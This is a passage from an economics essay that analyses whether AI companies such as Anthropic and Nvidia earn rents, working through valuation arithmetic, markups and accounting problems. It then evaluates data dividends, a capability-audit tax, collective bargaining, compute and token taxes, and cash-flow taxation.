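The suppliers carry some of the risk too, because they help finance their own customer. Anthropic (2026) announced that Nvidia, TSMC, Google, Microsoft, Broadcom, AMD and the memory maker Micron had together bought $26.0 billion of its shares alongside the public sale. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) describes another deal, in which banks and investors will buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic, and Broadcom has agreed to absorb losses if Anthropic defaults.

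Arrangements like these can make suppliers look more profitable than they are. Suppose a chip maker earns $6 billion on a sale and uses $2 billion of it to buy the customer's shares. If the customer later fails and the shares become worthless, the chip maker has earned only $4 billion on the deal.

### What a price of $1.75 trillion implies

A company can be worth a great deal while making no profit, because a share is a claim on its future profits. Investors value the share by adding up those profits, discounted for delay and risk.

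Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each. They rose 17 percent on the first day of trading, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). The company's accounts did not change that day, so the share price is at best a rough measure of future profit.

To estimate the profit that price implies, suppose that Anthropic pays no dividends for five years, reinvests its cash, and issues no more shares. An investor who wants 10 percent a year then needs the company to be worth $1.75 trillion × 1.1⁵, or about $2.8 trillion, in late 2031. If it then trades at 20 times its yearly profit, as a large company that is still growing might, Anthropic will need to earn about $141 billion a year after tax. Other assumptions give different figures.

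| Return investors require | Profit needed if valued at 20 times profit | Profit needed if valued at 30 times profit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | $141 billion | $94 billion |
| 15% a year | $176 billion | $117 billion |

Alphabet made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024. If Anthropic kept a quarter of its revenue as profit, it would need revenue of $375 billion to $705 billion, five to nine times its current rate. Using a different method, PitchBook (2026) estimated in June that a valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. Scaled in proportion to a valuation of $1.75 trillion, that is $625 billion to $815 billion. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) concludes that Anthropic would need yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions just to recoup what it has promised to spend on compute.

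The same method gives a rough idea of how much of that profit would be a normal return. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $141 billion raised before the flotation. The flotation and the sale to suppliers brought in about $118 billion more. To give investors a 10 percent annual return on that $259 billion, Anthropic would need to be worth about $417 billion in 2031, which at 20 times profit means earning $21 billion a year. So if the stock market's valuation is right, about $120 billion of the $141 billion annual profit would be more than a normal return on investors' money.

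That doesn't make the $120 billion rent by the stricter test. The money put in before 2026 was at much greater risk, and other ventures failed, as in the earlier example of five ventures with one winner. If people expected only one in three such companies to succeed, $63 billion a year would be a normal return. The $259 billion also leaves out what employees invested by accepting shares instead of higher salaries. But the odds of success would have to be about one in seven to explain the whole amount, and most of the money arrived in 2026, when Anthropic was already one of the industry's leaders.

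Most of the gain has already gone to early owners, since investors raised Anthropic's valuation from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026.

### Signs of competition

A valuation of $1.75 trillion assumes that Anthropic will be able to charge well above its costs for many years, but Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In an extreme case, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

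Falling prices help users, but they don't show that profit is low. If a company cuts its price from $10 to $1 while its cost falls from $4 to 40 cents, it still keeps 60 percent of the price. Rent depends on whether competition forces prices down faster than costs. Anthropic's filing gives a small sign that it might. Between the second and third quarters, price cuts on new models and discounts in customers' contracts reduced revenue by about $600 million, or about 5 percent of second-quarter revenue.

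Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are close behind closed ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months on a broad set of benchmarks. In cybersecurity the gap was six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

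How much a company can earn from a new model depends on how long free models take to catch up. Suppose the model costs $3 billion in research, earns $1 billion a month above its running costs, and earns nothing above them once a free model catches up. The company only recovers its research costs if that takes three months, and makes a $3 billion profit if it takes six.

Anthropic's revenue depends on new models. More than 80 percent of it comes from models released in the past six months, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). Revenue growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to rivals having better models for a time. By Schumpeter's test, profit is innovation profit if a company loses it as soon as it stops improving. Business customers can move their spending to a rival quickly. Sacra notes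 that many companies use both Anthropic and OpenAI, and that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic began competing with it.

Customers kept paying for some Anthropic models after open-weight models had caught up with them on benchmarks. Either the benchmarks don't measure some qualities that customers care about, or switching is harder than it looks. The most capable models also still sell at a premium. Fable 5.1 costs five times as much per token as Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5.

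An open-weight model still costs money to use because it has to run on chips. If customers switch from Claude to Kimi, Anthropic loses its margin on them, but the owners of the chips still earn theirs. Competition between models is therefore evidence against lasting rents for model companies, but not for chip owners.

### Looking for rent in company accounts

The most direct way to measure rent is to subtract a normal return on capital from a company's profit. Nvidia earned about $73 billion after tax in the year to January 2025 and ended the year with about $79 billion of shareholders' equity on its books. If a normal return is 10 percent, that equity would have earned about $8 billion, so the remaining $65 billion looks like rent.

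The accounts understate Nvidia's capital, though, because they treat research as an expense even when its results stay useful for years. Nvidia spent about $38 billion on research over the five years to January 2025. Adding all of it raises the capital to $117 billion and the normal return to $12 billion, which still leaves more than $60 billion of profit unexplained. That remainder could be a normal return only if Nvidia's investors had run an extraordinary risk.

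The treatment of research matters far more for Anthropic. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of the $8.9 billion it spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. If about $6 billion went to research, then how much profit Anthropic made depends on how much of that research was still useful in July. In general,

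adjusted profit = reported profit + research spending − the value that research lost over the period.

Anthropic's operating loss of $0.7 billion is accurate if its past and new research together lost $6 billion of value. If they lost only $3 billion, the company made a profit of $2.3 billion. Azhar's figure suggests that models lose their value within months, but the methods behind them may last much longer, since each model builds on the previous one. Nobody publishes a figure for how long the methods last, and Anthropic may not know.

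Economists also compare a product's price with the cost of producing one more unit. Companies don't publish that cost, so economists infer the markup, meaning the price divided by that cost, from

markup = θ / s

where θ is the percentage by which output rises when a company uses 1 percent more of some input, and s is the share of revenue it spends on that input. In a perfectly competitive market, the two are equal and the markup is 1. Serving twice as many requests takes roughly twice as many chips, so θ is about 1 for the compute that serves Anthropic's customers. In the first half of 2026 that compute cost less than 18 percent of revenue, so Anthropic charged more than five times what it cost.

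That markup doesn't prove monopoly, because it leaves out customer support, sales, payments to the cloud companies that resell Claude and, most importantly, research, which the margin over running costs has to pay for. Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger found a similar gap between markups and profits across the American economy in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (2020). Average markups rose from 21 percent above cost in 1980 to 61 percent in 2016, but average profits rose only from 1 percent of sales to 8 percent, partly because companies' fixed costs also grew.

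### Can rent and profit be separated at all?

Franklin Fisher and John McGowan argued in *On the Misuse of Accounting Rates of Return to Infer Monopoly Profits* (1983) that economists can't identify monopoly profits from company accounts. If a laboratory spends $100 on a model that brings in nothing in its first year and $121 at the end of the second, its true return is 10 percent a year. If that is the normal return, the laboratory earns no rent. But an accountant who spreads the cost evenly over the two years reports a loss of $50 in the first and a profit of $71 in the second. Only $50 of the model's cost is left in the books by then, so the second year's return is 142 percent. Someone could conclude from the first year's accounts that the laboratory was failing and from the second year's that it was a monopoly.

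Growth distorts reported profits further. If the same laboratory starts a $300 model in its second year, the accountant also subtracts $150 for the new model and reports a loss of $79, although every project earns 10 percent. AI companies are in much the same position. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2023 (You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*), so in any given year it is paying for models that will earn most of their money later.

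In *Accounting for Factorless Income* (2019), Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman studied a related problem for the whole American economy, which is how to explain the income left over after subtracting wages and an estimate of what capital costs. This income could be rent, a return on capital that statisticians fail to count, such as research, or the result of an underestimate of the return investors require. All three explanations fit the same totals, though Karabarbounis and Neiman thought the last was the most promising. Anthropic's $120 billion a year could be any mixture of the three.

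Some economists replied to Fisher and McGowan that accounting returns are imperfect but still informative. They can be informative when they are far enough from a normal return. Nvidia's profit is so high that no reasonable way of accounting for its research would bring it down to a normal return, although its accounts can't show how much of the excess is scarcity rent, monopoly rent or the reward for a long, risky investment in AI. For Anthropic, changing the assumed useful life of research by a few months can turn a loss into a profit.

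## Payments for the use of data

Company accounts can't yet show how much of an AI company's income is rent, so some people propose charging for the data instead. The proposals range from a tax to a compulsory royalty, and few would fall only on rent.

### Why small payments disappointed

In February 2019, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed a "data dividend" that would give Californians a share of what technology companies earn from their data. He didn't say how to calculate it, and the state never adopted one. Even if Facebook had given away its entire 2018 profit of about $22 billion, each of its roughly 2.3 billion users would have received less than $10.

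Text brings in even less per person. Reddit had sold data licences worth $203 million by early 2024. Jia and colleagues point out that the volunteers who wrote the posts got none of it. Split equally among the roughly 270 million people who used the site each week, the money would have come to about 75 cents each. Reddit could have paid prolific writers more, but working out who had contributed what might have cost more than 75 cents a person.

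In a 2021 report on data dividends, Vincent, a computer scientist at Simon Fraser University, and his co-authors similarly advised against calculating individual payments for data that people had already supplied. They suggested taxing companies according to how much they depended on data, using the number of users as a rough measure, and spending the money on public goods.

### A tax on unexplained capability

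In June 2026, Vincent replaced the number of users with the capability of a company's models. Every known way of building a capable model uses enormous amounts of data, much of it public. He would therefore presume that a capable model owes a lot to common data unless its owner can show otherwise. He calls this a "presumptive commons-rent tax", and it would work like this:

1. Auditors measure what the model can do. The more capable it is, the more its owner has to explain.
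2. The tax authority presumes that a fixed share of the rent from the model came from common data. Vincent suggests 50 percent as a placeholder.
3. To lower the tax, the company lists its data sources, states how it acquired each one, and provides proof, such as a licence.
4. The company also shows how much it used each source in training, and runs experiments to find out which sources gave the model its abilities.
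5. Auditors decide how much of the model's ability this evidence explains, and the tax authority reduces the taxable amount to match.

In Vincent's example, a system earns $10 billion of rent a year, so the taxable amount starts at $5 billion. If the company can trace half of the data's contribution to licensed or similar sources, the taxable amount falls to $2.5 billion.

Vincent leaves the tax rate open. At a rate of 40 percent, the company would owe $1 billion instead of $2 billion, so it would be willing to pay up to $1 billion a year for the licences that lowered its tax. Writers could then charge for their work even if courts let companies train on it for free. But the government would lose that $1 billion in tax, and in most data deals so far the publisher or platform has kept the money.

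A company that licensed all its data and could prove that this data produced its model's abilities would owe almost no tax. Vincent therefore describes it as a tax on unexplained capability rather than capability itself. People who think AI companies owe the public for inherited knowledge may find this too lenient, because a company that licenses a geometry textbook pays the publisher but pays nothing for Euclid's ideas.

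The tax would depend heavily on the auditors. Vincent would have tax authorities set the rules, a public technical board maintain the standards, and courts settle disputes. He accepts that the scheme fails if the companies capture the auditors. Companies would also have a reason to make their models perform worse on the auditors' tests than they do for customers.

The experiments also have a problem when data sources are interchangeable. If a company licenses one of two such newspaper archives and takes the other for free, removing the licensed archive wouldn't make the model any worse, so the company would get no credit for having paid. Auditors would need another rule for dividing the credit.

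Companies could also avoid the tax by relabelling their data. Google could license YouTube's videos to itself, or a laboratory could have a model rewrite web pages and call the result its own. Vincent would examine licences between related companies the way tax authorities examine prices between branches of a multinational. He would also apply the same obligations to generated text as to the text it was based on.

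### Finding the $10 billion

Vincent gives no method for finding the $10 billion. Depending on how quickly its research lost value, Anthropic either lost $0.7 billion or made $2.3 billion in the first half of 2026. With a presumed share of 50 percent, and before an auditor had looked at any data, the taxable amount would be zero in the first case and less than $1.15 billion in the second, because some of the $2.3 billion is a normal return.

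A government that could measure rent accurately would have less need for the rest of the scheme. A 20 percent tax on the whole $10 billion raises the same $2 billion as a 40 percent tax on half of it, and a tax on true rent doesn't discourage investment, whatever the source of the rent. The audits would encourage companies to license data and let those that had paid for their data owe less. That may be fairer, but it has to be worth the cost of the audits.

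The tax would also miss any rent that chip makers earn because chips are scarce. Vincent would tax any company that profits from a capable model, even if it didn't train the model, but applying that to a chip maker would be a stretch.

### Letting writers bargain together

Antitrust law generally prohibits independent sellers from agreeing on prices, which keeps writers from bargaining together. In the earlier example of a laboratory that needs only one of two newspaper archives, each newspaper gets 17 out of 100 if they negotiate separately and 25 if they negotiate together.

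Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, give a broader argument for allowing collective bargaining. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero. People can earn a living by producing it only if something, such as copyright or secrecy, keeps the price up. Because AI can extract the substance of an article without repeating its wording, copyright protects writers less than it did, and more people may decide to keep what they know secret. They propose instead that trusted organisations hold the information of large groups and release it on negotiated terms.

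American law already makes some exceptions of this kind. RadicalxChange cites the Capper-Volstead Act of 1922, which lets farmers' cooperatives bargain together. In its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Trump administration asked Congress to consider a similar exception for rights holders who negotiate with AI companies. The law firm Baker Botts notes that such negotiations could otherwise raise antitrust concerns. A bill in Congress, the Protect Working Musicians Act, would give the exception to independent musicians and labels, as Houghton (2026) reports in *Indie Artists May Soon Negotiate Directly with AI, Streamers*.

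But the right to negotiate together is worth little if companies can use the work for free. The administration would let writers negotiate as a group, but the White House also asked Congress not to decide when a company needs a licence. In September 2026, the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI's defence that training on copyrighted text is legal (Giella 2026, *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*).

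Writers would still have some bargaining power over new work. Suppose a group of newspapers has old articles worth $80 million a year to a laboratory and new ones worth $20 million. If the laboratory already has copies of the old articles and can legally train on them, the newspapers can withhold only the new ones. Splitting that value evenly would give them $10 million a year, compared with $50 million if they could withhold everything. RadicalxChange would add binding arbitration when talks stall, so that a company couldn't refuse to agree. The arbitrator would have to set a price for text that a court might later rule companies can use without paying.

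Bargaining would take rent from AI companies that earn any, but where competition has already eliminated the rent, users would pay. In the $40 example, if one group controlled all the text and charged both competing sellers $30 a unit, the price would rise from $60 to $90 and the users' gain would fall from $40 to $10. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that collective action could create an unhealthy "labor cartel".

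### Compulsory licences in India

In a December 2025 working paper, an Indian government committee recommended that AI companies be allowed to train on any copyrighted work they can lawfully access, and that owners have no right to opt out. Companies would have to pay a royalty, but only once they started selling the product. The European Commission's *Generative AI copyright licensing* (2025) describes the royalty as a fixed percentage of a company's worldwide gross revenue. A new central body would collect it, and according to Civilsdaily, an Indian exam-preparation site, government-appointed experts would set the rate.

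This arrangement prevents individual owners from holding out for more money. Because companies pay a share of revenue, it also burdens start-ups less than a flat fee would. But the payments might bear little relation to what each work contributed. Only registered works would qualify, according to *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments*, a critique of the plan, so most forum users would get nothing. LexisNexis reports that a publisher's web traffic and reputation would affect its share. Jia and Nagaraj found that access to the full text improved models' recall most for less popular books, so paying by traffic could favour works that contribute less to a model.

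According to the critique, royalties would come from "profit revenues" rather than gross revenue. A 2 percent royalty on Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would have been $340 million, while a royalty on its operating profit would have been nothing, because the company made an operating loss.

A charge on worldwide revenue also becomes a problem if other countries copy it. If 25 countries each took 2 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, together they would take half of it.

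The proposal has stalled. The committee promised a second paper by February 2026 but still hadn't prepared it in October, according to the Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). Intepat's *AI Training and Copyright in India* reports that Nasscom, the software industry's association and a member of the committee, dissented. It wants companies to be able to train for free unless the copyright owner opts out.

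Indian courts haven't decided whether companies need a licence. Chambers' *Delhi High Court's ANI v OpenAI* explains that an order in the news agency ANI's case left that question for trial. OpenAI now argues that Indian copyright law can't cover training on servers abroad, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI challenges Indian copyright law's reach over AI training done abroad* (2026). If OpenAI wins, a royalty that depends on Indian copyright would be hard to collect from any company that trains its models elsewhere.

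### Levies on revenue

A levy on sales avoids that difficulty because it applies wherever a company has customers. ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy* reports that Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, has proposed one for every commercial AI provider in Europe, including foreign ones. The rate would be 1 to 1.5 percent of European revenue, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Mistral's CEO Proposes a European Revenue Levy on AI to Compensate Creators*, and the money would go to a fund for culture. In return, AI companies would get legal certainty. A company with $10 billion of European revenue would pay $100 million to $150 million a year, at most a tenth of what Anthropic paid to settle one lawsuit.

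Mariana Mazzucato and Fausto Gernone made a similar proposal in *AI Should Help Fund Creative Labor* (2025). They would charge the largest AI providers a share of gross revenue, and independent grant councils would distribute the money over several years across regions and disciplines. Artists would apply for grants, so nobody would need to work out whose pictures had trained which model. Bot Populi's *Who Pays for the Commons* argues for sharing a levy on AI services more widely, among public institutions and the people who produce or look after information.

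Revenue is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to rent. Suppose two companies each have revenue of $10 billion, and their costs, including a normal return, are $6 billion and $9.9 billion. A 2 percent levy on revenue takes $200 million from each. The first company still has $3.8 billion of rent, but the second is now $100 million short of a normal return and may raise its prices or leave the market.

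A levy on revenue makes more sense if writers are suppliers, who are owed payment whether or not the buyer earns any rent, just as a bakery owes the farmer who supplies its wheat. But a levy justified this way lacks the main economic advantage of a tax on rent.

### When payment speeds up displacement

Paying creators for their data can also lose them customers. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a marketplace such as Shutterstock, which sells both photographers' pictures and pictures made by an AI trained on them. Two creators, one better than the other, sell through the platform. Each gets a share of the revenue from her own sales and leaves if her income doesn't cover her costs. If she leaves, the platform loses her training data. The platform sets one price for both creators' pictures and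 another for AI pictures. Customers differ in taste, and the AI can match any taste exactly.

If the platform doesn't pay for training data, it has to keep the creators' pictures fairly cheap so that the weaker creator keeps some customers. Otherwise she will leave and the AI will get worse. If the platform shares AI revenue with the creators, the weaker one will stay even if nobody buys her pictures. The platform can then raise the price of the creators' pictures and steer customers to the AI.

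The table applies the paper's formulas to the values in one of the paper's illustrations, scaled to 1,000 customers and convenient prices. Creators receive 30 percent of revenue from their own pictures. In the last column, they also split 30 percent of AI revenue equally.

| | No payment for data | Payment for data |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a creator's picture | $3.51 | $6.25 |
| Price of an AI picture | $5.50 | $5.50 |
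| Weaker creator's customers | 49 | 0 |
| Stronger creator's customers | 349 | 75 |
| AI customers | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker creator's income after costs | $0 | $712 |
| Stronger creator's income after costs | $277 | $814 |
| Platform's profit | $4,289 | $3,889 |
| Consumer surplus | $621 | $28 |

The AI is equally good and costs the same in both cases, so the creators lose customers only because the platform changes the price of their pictures. The creators still end up richer, but the platform earns $400 less and customers lose almost all their surplus. The total gain rises by about $255 because the AI matches people's tastes better than the creators' pictures do.

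As AI improves, the creators keep the same number of customers if they are not paid for their data, because the platform still needs to prevent the weaker one from leaving. If they are paid, the stronger creator loses customers too, until the AI serves everyone.

This result depends on a platform that controls both prices and that loses the data of anyone who leaves. That fits a picture marketplace better than a frontier laboratory. OpenAI doesn't set the price of novels, and novelists can't remove their books from a model that has already learned from them. Even on a marketplace, the weaker creator wins some customers back if getting the right picture from the AI takes a lot of effort. And if the platform pays creators according to how much they improve the AI, a creator whose pictures add little may earn too little to stay.

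A government might require payment for data if it wants illustrators to have an income, but might not if it wants them to keep their customers.

### Paying contributors or paying everyone

If one of these schemes raised $5 billion a year, it would pay the owners of the roughly 500,000 works in the Anthropic settlement $10,000 per work, or every American about $15, or everyone in the world about 61 cents. Paying every American $1,000 a year would take $340 billion, more than four times Anthropic's annualized revenue as of the end of October 2026.

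Paying identified contributors can therefore make a real difference to them, but many contributors would be hard to identify. Jia and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1,800 datasets, over 70 percent of which left out licence information. Intermediaries are also often better at claiming payment than the people who did the work. Verso's *Labor Not Property* argues that fighting AI companies through copyright serves record labels and licensing companies and is unlikely to help artists.

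RadicalxChange prefers targeted payments because they show people which new work would improve a model, and it would pay contributors in shares rather than cash. Payments can only guide writing that people haven't done yet, so for old text there is less reason to target them instead of paying everyone or spending the money on public goods. Mazzucato and Gernone's grants would also pay for future work, but councils would choose the work by their own standards, not by what would improve models.

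Vincent would likewise use markets for new data, where people can agree on a price in advance, and broad public spending for data that companies already have. But once a company buys a new article, the writer can no longer withhold it, so the first sale has to include payment for the company's later uses of it.

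## Taxes on computing, AI output and excess profit

An AI company would owe a charge for data whether or not it earned any rent, so some economists would rather tax the rent itself. Korinek and Lockwood advise governments to tax rents heavily where they can identify them and to leave the normal return untaxed, because taxing it stops projects that would otherwise only just attract investors.

### Which AI assets are like land

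Korinek and Lockwood model an economy that produces everything with two inputs: machines, which people can make more of, and a fixed factor such as land. A tax on income from machines leads people to build fewer of them, so the economy produces less later, while a tax on income from the fixed factor only changes who has the money. If the government can't tell the two kinds of income apart and has to tax them at one rate, the best rate is higher than it would be for machines alone, because part of the tax falls on the fixed factor and doesn't reduce production.

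Their fixed factors in an AI economy include land, radio spectrum, unique datasets, orbital slots for satellites and rare earth deposits. They warn that an asset may only look fixed, because people find more rare earths when searching is profitable. Some data also only looks fixed. Nobody can produce more newspapers from 1990, but a company can collect more chatbot conversations by attracting more users, and it would try less hard if the government taxed away what it earned from them.

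Korinek and Lockwood classify compute as reproducible capital because factories can make more chips. They would tax it mainly in a much more distant future, when AI systems own most of the capital and use the output for their own purposes, so that taxes on wages and human spending raise little. In their model, the best yearly tax on the AI systems' capital then equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists often put at about 4 percent.

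They accept taxes on tokens sooner, but only when the buyer is the final consumer. According to a *New York Times* article extracted on TaxProf Blog, Lockwood's reasoning implies taxing someone who uses ChatGPT to write a love letter but not someone who uses it to build an advertising campaign, because the government can tax the company's profit from the campaign instead.

All of this is subject to their caveat about quasi-rent, that a tax on what existing models earn can still discourage companies from training new ones. Korinek is an unpaid member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, but Anthropic had no say in the analysis.

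### Taxing chips and data centres

A compute tax could apply to the ownership of AI chips, the hours they run, the calculations they perform or the electricity they use. *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (Economic Forces, 2026), by the economist Brian Albrecht, names the politician Andrew Yang and the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson as supporters. Johnson sees the tax as a way to slow automation. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, traces the idea to Bill Gates's 2017 proposal to tax robots.

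Tax incidence, meaning who ends up poorer because of a tax, depends on how easily buyers and sellers can change what they do. In a competitive market, for a small tax,

buyers' share of the tax = supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

where an elasticity is the percentage by which the quantity supplied or demanded changes when the price changes by 1 percent. The table shows who bears a levy of $1 per chip-hour if the demand elasticity is 1.

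| Supply of chips | Supply elasticity | AI companies pay more by | Chip owners receive less by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can get more chips this year | 0 | $0 | $1.00 |
| Owners can bring some old chips back into use | 0.25 | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| Factories can expand | 4 | $0.80 | $0.20 |
| Factories can make any number at the same cost | Unlimited | $1.00 | $0 |

So a compute levy taxes rent during a shortage, but the rent belongs to whoever owns the chips, often a cloud provider that has already paid Nvidia a high price for them. Nvidia loses only when cloud providers offer less for the next generation of chips.

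Suppose a chip-hour costs $2 to supply, including a normal return, and a shortage has pushed its price to $5. A $1 levy comes out of the owner's $3 of scarcity rent. But that rent also encourages companies to build more factories, so the levy makes the shortage last a little longer. Once supply has caught up and the price before the levy has fallen to $2, users pay $3, and they will keep bearing the levy unless the government repeals it.

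The levy also does a poor job of capturing rent that comes from better methods. If two companies each use a billion chip-hours a year and one earns five times as much as the other, both owe the same amount. A company that finds a way to do the same work with half the calculations halves its tax.

Companies can also move their training to avoid the tax. If a training run needs 100 million chip-hours, a levy of $1 per chip-hour adds $100 million to its cost, and the company will train abroad if that costs less than $100 million extra. Albrecht expects that a tax only in the United States would push training towards Canada or the Gulf states. Power supplies and American controls on chip exports limit how much training can move abroad quickly, but export controls don't apply between American states, so a state tax would be easier to avoid.

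A tax on data centres makes more sense as a way to charge them for harm they cause. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) surveys possible AI taxes and gives three reasons for having them: to discourage harmful activity, to share costs and gains more evenly, and to pay for oversight of AI. None of these reasons requires the companies to earn rent. The paper also argues that the tax base should match the harm. Suppose a data centre reserves 100 megawatts of grid capacity but uses only 60. A tax on electricity use encourages it to use less than 60, while a tax on reserved capacity encourages it to give up the 40 it doesn't need, which other customers may otherwise pay for. If the aim is to relieve a crowded grid, the tax also works when a data centre moves away.

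Defining the tax base is still difficult. Faivre and Cen ask whether electricity that powers a search engine counts as AI use when the searches later help to train a model. They report that Virginia has approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. A tax on all the electricity data centres use avoids the problem because it applies regardless of what the electricity is for.

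### Taxing tokens

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on tokens at the point of sale. At a 10 percent rate, an AI company that sells $1 of tokens would owe 10 cents to the government of the country where the customer is. The company therefore couldn't avoid the tax by moving its servers abroad, and a country with no AI companies of its own would still collect money. Only companies with revenue above a threshold would pay, and business use would be exempt.

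Irwin and colleagues worry that companies will under-report how many tokens they sell. A company can split the same text into more or fewer tokens, secretly answer with a cheaper model, or hide the tokens a model uses while it reasons. So cloud providers would check the reported numbers in stages:

1. The provider compares the AI company's reported tokens with its own records.
2. If that doesn't settle the matter, the company pays for the average number of tokens that its type of model uses.
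3. If that fails too, outside auditors inspect how the model generates its answers.

Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has solved the technical problems in the first two stages, so for now the tax would depend on the most intrusive stage. The auditors also have conflicts of interest. Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic and rent compute to it, and Google would be auditing itself for its Gemini models.

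The tax may not need most of this. If the rate is a percentage of the price, the authorities can look at the bill, as they do for a sales tax, and it doesn't matter how the company counts tokens. Counting matters more when a company bundles AI into a product such as an office suite, or when the tax is a fixed sum per token. A fixed sum would also be hard to keep at a sensible level. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* cites the critic Dave Friedman, who says prices per token have fallen about 200-fold a year. A charge of $1 per million tokens is 10 percent of a $10 price, but 2,000 percent once the price falls to 5 cents.

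Economists' main objection to a token tax is that it taxes business inputs. Suppose a law firm can review a contract for $100 with AI or $105 with a paralegal. A 10 percent token tax raises the cost of the AI review to $110, so the firm uses the paralegal. The review now costs $5 more and the government collects no token tax. If the government instead taxed the client's purchase of the review, the firm would still choose the cheaper method.

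Supporters can answer that governments already tax the paralegal's work. Across rich countries, taxes make up about a third of the cost of employing someone, or $35 of the $105. If the firm replaces her with AI and she doesn't find another job, the firm saves $5 and the government loses $35. Korinek and Lockwood also accept an argument Korinek made with the economist Joseph Stiglitz that taxing a technology can be worthwhile when it is costly to compensate the people who lose from it, because the tax encourages inventors to help workers rather than replace them.

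Irwin and colleagues can't use either argument, because they exempt business use. They present the token tax as one of several ways to tax automated work as heavily as human work, but the employers who replace workers would pay nothing. The exemption makes the tax more efficient but leaves it close to an ordinary sales tax on chatbots.

A token tax isn't a tax on rent, and users will pay it wherever competition has pushed prices down to cost. Irwin and colleagues don't settle how much of the tax companies would pass on to users, and they worry that people who can barely afford AI would stop using it. Governments may also face retaliation. The United States has threatened tariffs against countries that tax the revenue of its technology companies, so Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries act in groups.

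### Sharing the losses as well as the gains

A cash-flow tax is designed to fall only on rent. In the earlier example, five ventures each invested $10 billion, one of them brought in $60 billion, and taking half of the winner's profit left investors as a group with a loss. Under a 50 percent cash-flow tax, the government would instead pay half of each venture's costs at the start, so investors would put in $25 billion rather than $50 billion. Five years later, it would take half of the $60 billion. Investors would receive $30 billion for their $25 billion, a gain of 20 percent, which is the same return they would earn without the tax.

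The government has in effect bought half of every venture, including the four that failed. The table shows how the government fares with different prizes, discounting at the 10 percent annual return that investors require.

| Winner brings in | Investors' yearly return, with or without the tax | Government pays at the start | Government collects after five years | Government's gain in today's money |
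|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | 3.7% | $25 billion | $30 billion | −$6.4 billion |
| $80.5 billion | 10% | $25 billion | $40.3 billion | $0 |
| $151 billion | 25% | $25 billion | $75.5 billion | $21.9 billion |
| $200 billion | 32% | $25 billion | $100 billion | $37.1 billion |

When the ventures together earn exactly the normal return, the tax raises nothing. Any return above that is rent, and the government gets half of it without having to know how many ventures failed or how likely they were to succeed.

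But the result depends on the refunds. Korinek and Lockwood say that treating gains and losses equally is difficult to implement. If OpenAI's cash outflow in 2025 was close to its operating loss of about $21 billion, a 50 percent tax would have required the government to send it more than $10 billion. American companies can carry losses forward and deduct them from later profits, but a company that fails has no later profits. Google can deduct losses on a failed AI project from its search profits, while a start-up that fails with the same project gets nothing back. A profit tax without refunds therefore favours companies with other profits.

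The tax isn't perfectly neutral for founders either. If a founder works for five years for almost no salary, the company has almost no wages to deduct, so the government refunds almost nothing for her effort but still takes half of the proceeds.

A windfall tax applies only when profit passes a threshold, and it usually refunds nothing to ventures that fail, so the threshold has to leave the winner enough profit to cover the losses on the failures. In the example, investors in all five ventures earn 10 percent a year if the winner keeps $70.5 billion of profit. The government could take everything above that and the ventures would still have started. But if there had been ten ventures instead of five, the winner would have needed to keep about $151 billion. The government therefore has to know the odds investors faced to set the threshold, which it doesn't need to know for a cash-flow tax.

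American tax law already has half of a cash-flow tax. Since 2025, companies have had a permanent right to deduct the whole cost of equipment in the year they buy it. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, counts faster deductions among the tax preferences that help to fund the AI boom, and reports that five large technology companies received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. By Korinek and Lockwood's reasoning, the problem is the additional deduction for interest on money borrowed to buy the equipment, rather than the immediate deduction itself.

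Suppose a company buys $100 of chips that will bring in $110 a year later, a normal return of 10 percent. If it deducts the full cost immediately at a 21 percent tax rate, it saves $21 now and pays $23.10 a year later. At 10 percent interest those amounts are worth the same, so it effectively pays no tax on the normal return. If it also borrows the remaining $79 at 10 percent and deducts the $7.90 of interest, it saves another $1.66, which is a subsidy for an investment that would have broken even without it.

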